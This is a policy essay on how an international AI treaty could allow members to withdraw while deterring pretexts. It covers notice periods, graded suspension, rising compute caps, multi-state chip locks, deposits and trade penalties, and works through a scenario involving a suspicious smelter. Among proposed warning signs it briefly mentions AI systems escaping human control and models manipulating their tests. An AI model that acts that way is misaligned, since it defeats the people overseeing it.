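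Finke proposes four criteria, in descending order of priority, for any condition that would loosen or end an AI agreement. *Accuracy* means that the condition is met only when AI has become safe enough, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that a state has a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. *Verifiability* means that everyone can tell when the condition is met. *Precedent* means that similar conditions have worked in other treaties. Accuracy comes first partly because the members expect large economic benefits once development can safely resume.

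Finke rates seven arrangements as follows:

| Condition for loosening or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
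| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's qualitative judgments, and they are not entirely consistent, since the paper's text rates precedent for the first arrangement as low. The low marks for withdrawal still seem right, because a state can leave when AI is no safer than before, and the other states may never agree on whether its reasons were extraordinary. Withdrawal's one high mark is for sovereignty, so its main use is to persuade governments to sign.

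The incident condition does better in theory, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could manipulate it by causing an incident on purpose. A few incident-free years under the limits would also reveal little about what would happen without them. The condition based on safety progress rates highest on accuracy, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough. Finke considers several tests, such as whether paid testers can make a model produce harmful output, but recommends none.

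### Five years, with an exit for emergencies

Finke's recommendation combines three of these arrangements. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and would need the members' approval. If the members had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Until then, a member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

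The fixed term lets a state leave easily, without accusing anyone or citing an emergency. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject the proposed conditions in the fifth year and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could have the power to continue the agreement if unanimity seemed unlikely. That would reduce the risk of a single holdout ending it, but the group would presumably include the United States and China, the two states whose refusal would matter most. Developers who expected the agreement to end could also prepare for its expiry, and Finke warns that the limits might have to be widened to prevent this.

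The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and Finke wants members to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. The paper's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three, one fewer than Finke proposes.

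The MIRI draft's period is three times as long because Scher and colleagues want to protect everyone else from the state that leaves, which requires time to inspect and remove its chips. Finke's shorter period is meant to protect the departing state from an outsider that is catching up. Scher and colleagues would deal with that outsider through export controls and, as a last resort, Protective Actions. Which period makes more sense therefore depends largely on whether the members could stop a non-party from building dangerous AI.

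| Text | Trigger | Who judges it | Notice | Duties on leaving | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None needed | Nobody | Just over three months | None | None stated |
| Compute-cap draft (2023) | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | The departing state | Six months | State the events | None stated |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | The departing state | Twelve months | Give up or disable chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Continued exposure to Protective Actions |
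| Finke, withdrawal | Extraordinary events | Not specified | Four months | None stated | None stated |
| Finke, expiry | No agreement after five years on new conditions or an extension | The members together | None needed | None stated | The limits end for everyone |

### Whether a treaty could do without a withdrawal clause

Finke includes the withdrawal clause only because a state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. Otherwise, Finke would omit it, given the controversial use of such clauses in the ABM Treaty and the NPT and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty.

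An exit clause covers dangers from members as well as outsiders. A member might cheat, or it might become a threat while keeping to the compute cap, perhaps by finding a much more efficient way to train models. General treaty law offers almost no help against a member that complies. It offers some help against one that cheats, though another member acting alone could only suspend its own obligations.

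The rule on fundamental change of circumstances would not be a reliable substitute for a withdrawal clause either. Finke suggests that a non-party's unexpected rise could meet the rule's conditions. But the rule requires that the change was unforeseen, and governments that had discussed this danger before signing could hardly claim that. If they left out a withdrawal clause because they had judged the danger remote, their own records would be evidence that they had foreseen it.

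The Washington Naval Treaty partly supports Finke's view. It had no supreme-interests clause, and its limits on capital ships lasted until the earliest date a member could end them, when Japan's notice ended them for all members.

Leaving out the clause is also less risky in a five-year agreement than in one of unlimited duration like MIRI's, because a member that wants to leave can wait for the agreement to expire. A member with a bad reason to leave would therefore not need to invent an emergency. The wait could still last several years, which could be too long for a member with a good reason if a rival was close to ASI.

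## How an AI treaty could permit exit and deter pretexts

An AI treaty will probably need an exit clause for members that cannot wait for it to expire, but a member that simply wants to race could use the same clause. Designs for the clause can be compared by which pretexts they would block, which honest exits they would obstruct, and whether other members could check that the conditions for exit had been met.

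### Measurable triggers and proof

A self-judged clause can let a government leave because of what it believes about its rival. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an AI pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. A government with that view could sincerely invoke a supreme-interests clause soon after joining. With a measurable trigger, it would have to point to something China had done, such as training a model above the compute cap.

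Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or pause when they appear. The signs include unusual growth in computing use, AI systems doing more AI research on their own, and models trying to manipulate their tests in cleverer ways. Wagman wants these signs to trigger a slowdown, but a treaty could also let a member loosen its limits when the signs appear in a rival's programme. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Washington and Beijing to define which security threats from AI would justify slowing down.

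Inspectors can check some of these signs by counting chips and measuring electricity, but only the company itself knows how much of its research AI is doing. Any list will also miss dangers that the drafters did not foresee. For example, a rival that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing would break no compute limit. A treaty with only measurable triggers would stop members from leaving over vague complaints, but also over new kinds of threats. To let members respond to such threats, the treaty could keep a self-judged clause with a longer notice period.

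A treaty could also require a departing state to show its evidence to inspectors or an expert panel. This would expose an invented threat, but if the evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message, showing it could reveal how it was obtained. Confidential hearings would reduce that risk. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA has long used satellite images and documents from its members' intelligence services.

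An AI treaty could let a state leave sooner if a panel confirmed its claim about a rival's conduct. The panel would rule only on the facts, because no great power is likely to let it forbid withdrawal. An honest state would have a reason to share its evidence, and a state with a pretext would have to wait longer.

The accused state may refuse to let inspectors in. Under the MIRI draft, it could block an inspection as a Council member, reject particular inspectors, or point to the limit of 20 inspections a year. Removing the accused state's vote would stop it from blocking inspections in the Council. But if a refusal counted as full proof of cheating, a state looking for an excuse could ask to inspect a military base that its rival would never open. A refusal should therefore justify only a small, temporary loosening of the treaty's limits on AI.

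### Suspension in steps

If a small suspicion allows only a small response, a pretext gains a state little and a false alarm does less damage. An AI treaty could use steps like these:

| What the evidence shows | What the worried member may do | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplained sign, such as heavy power use at an undeclared site | Demand an explanation and an inspection | A satisfactory answer |
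| The host refuses inspectors, or they find undeclared chips | Prepare a larger training run without starting it | Access to the site, or registration of the chips |
| The panel confirms a run above the cap | Train with the same amount of computing, for 90 days | The violator stops and puts the model under guard |
| The violator carries on after 90 days | Withdraw on one month's notice | Nothing, since withdrawal is permanent |

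The main drawback is that a member whose rival really is about to succeed loses time at each step. The treaty could reduce this delay by letting the member go straight to the third step once the panel confirms a violation.

Preparation is easy to reverse, but training is hard to reverse because a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of the model's files. Any model trained at the third step would therefore have to stay in a guarded data centre from the start.

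*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a limit that inspectors could loosen and restore more easily. Chips would sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's text output, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when training a model together. At the second step, a member could install faster connections while inspectors watched and leave them switched off.

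Inspections should continue throughout a suspension. When Russia suspended New START, both sides soon lost their inspections and data, and such a gap would do more damage to an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors locate the chips once and then use cameras to make sure none leave. If the cameras were off for six months, inspectors would have to start the count again, and a government could say that it had lost some chips in the meantime.

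A duty to keep admitting inspectors during a suspension would prevent a state from using the suspension to hide something. It would also burden a state at war that fears inspectors will reveal its sites to an enemy, a fear Russia expressed about its bomber bases. Inspectors from neutral countries might ease that fear. The other members would know at once if a state violated this duty by turning inspectors away.

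### A compute cap that rises with a rival's

The London treaty of 1930 let its members match an outsider's new warships, and an AI treaty could let its members match the computing power an outsider uses to train a model. If the cap was 10²⁴ FLOP and a non-party completed a training run of 3 × 10²⁴, each member could train models with up to that much computing while the rest of the treaty stayed in force. Members could then no longer use one rival's large model as an excuse to abandon every limit.

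Finke also expects the cap to rise in steps, but only as AI becomes safer. An escalator would raise it when the danger had grown, so each increase should lapse after a fixed time unless the members renew it. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body change the cap immediately if waiting would endanger security, and MIRI explains that the change lasts 30 days unless the Council objects.

The escalator would depend on estimates of how much computing a rival had used. If two members each overestimated the other's latest run by 25 per cent and trained up to the estimate, four such rounds would raise the cap to 2.4 times its original level, even though neither wanted a race. The treaty could let the cap rise only to an amount that inspectors had confirmed, but members would then fall behind a rival that hid some of its computing. They would also fall behind a rival that used the same computing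 more efficiently, because efficiency gains would not raise the cap.

### How much notice to require

A notice period long enough to stop a member from suddenly leaving to race ahead also binds an honest member while an outsider catches up. Suppose a non-party starts building a data centre for a training run that the treaty forbids to members, and construction takes *b* months. A member notices after *d* months and immediately gives *n* months' notice. The non-party can begin training after *b* months, but the member is bound until month *d + n*, so the member is exposed for max(0, *d + n − b*) months.

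If the member notices after one month, its exposure is:

| Notice period | Four-month build | Twelve-month build |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1 month | 0 months |
| Twelve months | 9 months | 1 month |

Finke's four-month figure is the build time of the fastest frontier data centre so far, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group. The fastest planned build for a centre using a gigawatt of power was 12 months. Finke assumed that the cap would be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. If the notice period matches the four-month build, the member is exposed for as long as it takes to detect the construction. If detection takes one month, a three-month notice period would remove the exposure.

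The result also depends on the size of the cap, and Finke warns that smaller data centres could take less time to build. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is so low that ten thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach it in about three days. A non-party that already had those chips in a working data centre would need no construction time, so a member would be exposed for five months if the notice period were four months, and for thirteen months if it were twelve. Since even a short notice period leaves an honest member exposed, a treaty with a cap this low has to keep chips away from non-parties, as MIRI proposes.

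The formula leaves out several other things:

- Training takes time after construction ends. If a large run takes three months, the nine months of exposure in the table fall to six.
- The member may need time to restart its own programme after the treaty releases it, which adds to the exposure.
- An existing lead in AI gives the member some protection, because the non-party has to catch up before it can overtake.
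- Secret research reduces that lead, and a secret construction site takes longer to notice.

The gap between the United States and China matters most if China stays outside the treaty. Finke assumes that China is about seven months behind, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts the gap at eight months. An eight-month lead would cut exposure from nine months to roughly one, but the lead would probably shrink while the treaty held American developers back.

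If both countries join and the United States cheats in secret, China would start from behind, and the notice period would delay it further. The United States can therefore tolerate a longer notice period than China can, although a long one would also protect China if the United States left openly.

A treaty could permit exit and deter pretexts by setting two notice periods. A member that relied only on its own judgment would have to give twelve months' notice, while one whose evidence the panel had confirmed would give three. The panel would have to work quickly, since each month of review would leave an honest member exposed for another month.

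### Duties after leaving

The MIRI draft would make a departing state give up its chip clusters, which would obstruct almost any honest exit. A less strict treaty could let the state keep its chips but require it to admit inspectors for, say, two more years and not pass chips or models to others. This would burden a state planning a secret project much more than one with a real emergency, which would give up only some secrecy.

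A state that had left could still shut the inspectors out, but the others would at least know it had done so. They could also make benefits depend on accepting inspections after withdrawal. MIRI's proposal would offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and the contracts for that access could require inspections to continue after a member leaves, much as nuclear suppliers can reserve a right to demand their exports back.

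### Chip locks that several states control

Members could also make leaving slower by building limits into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can check and restrict what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how several states could jointly control these limits.

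In the basic design, a chip accepts new rules only if every approving state has signed them digitally. Rules expire after a period such as three months, and a chip whose rules have expired shuts down. A state that left the treaty could not change the rules alone. It would have to break the chips' locks or make new chips without locks, and the other members would have time to react.

One objection is that no government will give a rival the power to switch off its data centres. The rival could refuse to sign the next set of rules until it got concessions on something else. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger if the rival has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's and keep using its own.

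They suggest that a majority of the approving states could extend the existing rules if the members cannot agree on new ones. Chips whose rules have expired could fall back on a basic set that still allows small computations and perhaps the use of models already confirmed as safe. Each chip could also carry two security processors, one made by each bloc, and stop working if their outputs differ, so that neither bloc could use a back door.

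A majority rule does not help if the United States and China are the only approvers. If an extension needs both signatures, either country can coerce the other by threatening not to sign. If it needs only one, each can keep extending old rules for its own chips, even after both have agreed on stricter ones. A third approver would solve this only if both countries trusted it not to side with the other. The fallback rules would help more, but Aarne and Petrie expect them to be very hard to build into early versions. The paired processors protect against sabotage but not against a refusal to sign.

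Locks would also hurt an honest state whose rival had broken the locks on its chips, since the honest state would need time to unlock its own. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once.

The technology is also not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of these locks in less than two years and add it to existing chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a later estimate that the locks might still need several years.

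### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In one of their more speculative ideas, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An AI treaty could apply the same penalty to a member that left without good reason.

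This deposit would work better than a large payment on joining, because a state would lose the chips only if it left. The payment would be gone whatever the state did afterwards, so a state that planned to leave would make it as readily as an honest one.

Patell and Guest acknowledge serious difficulties. A state could wait until the host had to return its chips and then leave, so they prefer an arrangement with no end date. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, since even a large deposit might look small to a country that expected powerful AI to transform its economy. A strong state might also take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them first. A state that left because a rival had cheated would lose its chips just when it needed them, unless the treaty returned them once a panel had confirmed its reason for leaving.

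Members would also have to decide who imposes the penalty. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal made its main penalty nearly automatic. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect the accused state. An AI treaty could copy this by applying penalties unless the members agreed to excuse the departing state. Patell and Guest warn that penalties that cannot be stopped could be disastrous after a false alarm, and suggest locking assets for a fixed time instead of destroying them.

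### Trade threats

Trade penalties need no new technology. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure mutual limits. The threat is meant to get China to sign, but members could also use it against a state considering withdrawal.

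Recent experience makes the threat less credible. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the United States and China rapidly escalated trade and technology restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to roll them back. The Trump administration later held off new export controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described a conflict in American policy between making deals with China and strictly enforcing chip controls.

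China would therefore have reason to doubt that Washington would bear the cost of cutting trade over a disputed withdrawal. The United States could have similar doubts about Chinese threats. A trade penalty also harms a state with a real emergency as much as one with a pretext, unless the members make the penalty depend on the panel's findings. Its main advantage is that governments can lift it quickly if they turn out to be wrong.

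### How AI differs from missiles

Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but improvements in software may leave no visible trace. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice most large secret projects but might miss a few researchers using ordinary hardware. Scher and Thiergart add that developers could spread a training run over many modest data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding hidden sites.

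MIRI expects a non-party with little computing power would need many years of research before better software made up for the shortage. That estimate may not hold if AI systems do more of the research. Informants may be the best remaining source of evidence about a rival's software, and the MIRI draft would offer them and their families asylum. A treaty that lets a state leave because of a rival's software would have to accept evidence from informants, which is hard to confirm and easy to invent.

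Most arms treaties are also written on the assumption that a violator will still need good relations with other countries afterwards. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive lead in AI might not need them. They doubt that AI can provide such a lead, and think a government that shares this doubt may be easier to restrain.

In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, the risk of catastrophe needed to keep both sides in an agreement depends heavily on the value of winning the race. A 10 per cent risk could be enough if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power and the first to defect has a 75 per cent chance of winning. The exact figure is 11 per cent if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. But if winning is worth three times today's balance, the perceived risk has to exceed 56 per cent. Governments that expect a decisive lead would therefore stay only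 if they thought the race extremely dangerous.

The rival may also be a company. A developer might exceed the cap without its government's knowledge, and another country might still blame that government. Patell and Guest cite a study of the reaction to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

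A treaty could give the government a short time to stop the company and open its site to inspectors. If the government did so, no other member could use the incident as grounds for leaving. If it failed to, or if the violation happened again, the violation would count as the state's own, so that governments could not cheat through companies and deny involvement.

### A suspicious smelter

Suppose the United States and China belong to a treaty with MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. American satellites show that a disused aluminium smelter in China has started to draw 70 megawatts, although no metal is leaving the site. Scher and colleagues mention smelters as possible hiding places because they already have the power lines that a large data centre needs. That much power could run 100,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each, and they could reach the cap in about seven hours. But the owner may only be testing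 furnaces, or a company may be running existing models on chips it failed to register. When cheating is rare, a first alarm like this is probably false.

Under a self-judged clause with four months' notice, the president could announce withdrawal the next day without asking China for an explanation. American companies would start preparing larger training runs. China would see the preparations and probably give notice too. If the smelter turned out to be harmless, the United States could revoke its notice, but by then each side would have a new reason to distrust the other. If the site was training a model, it could do about 400 times the permitted computing before the United States was free to respond.

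Under a graded clause, the United States would first have to ask China for an explanation. It could use the AI safety channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Under the MIRI draft's deadlines, China would have five days to explain, and inspectors could enter a day after the Council called for an inspection. China would have no vote on whether to send them.

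If the inspectors found furnaces, the matter would end within about ten days. If they found a company's unregistered chips, China would move them to a monitored site, and the United States would have no grounds to exceed the cap. If China refused entry, the United States could prepare a larger training run but not start it. If the panel confirmed a secret training run, the United States could match it for 90 days while inspections continued in both countries, then leave the treaty on a month's notice if China did not stop.

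Even this faster procedure would give a real violator a useful head start. In ten days the site's operators could perform about 35 times the permitted computing, and they could copy the model and take it away before the inspectors arrived. The graded clause would work much better if members already tracked their chips well enough that nobody could hide 100,000 of them in a smelter.

A president who wanted to leave the treaty anyway would gain little from the incident. The president could still invoke the self-judged clause, but would have to give twelve months' notice, and the other members could compare the stated reason with the inspectors' findings.
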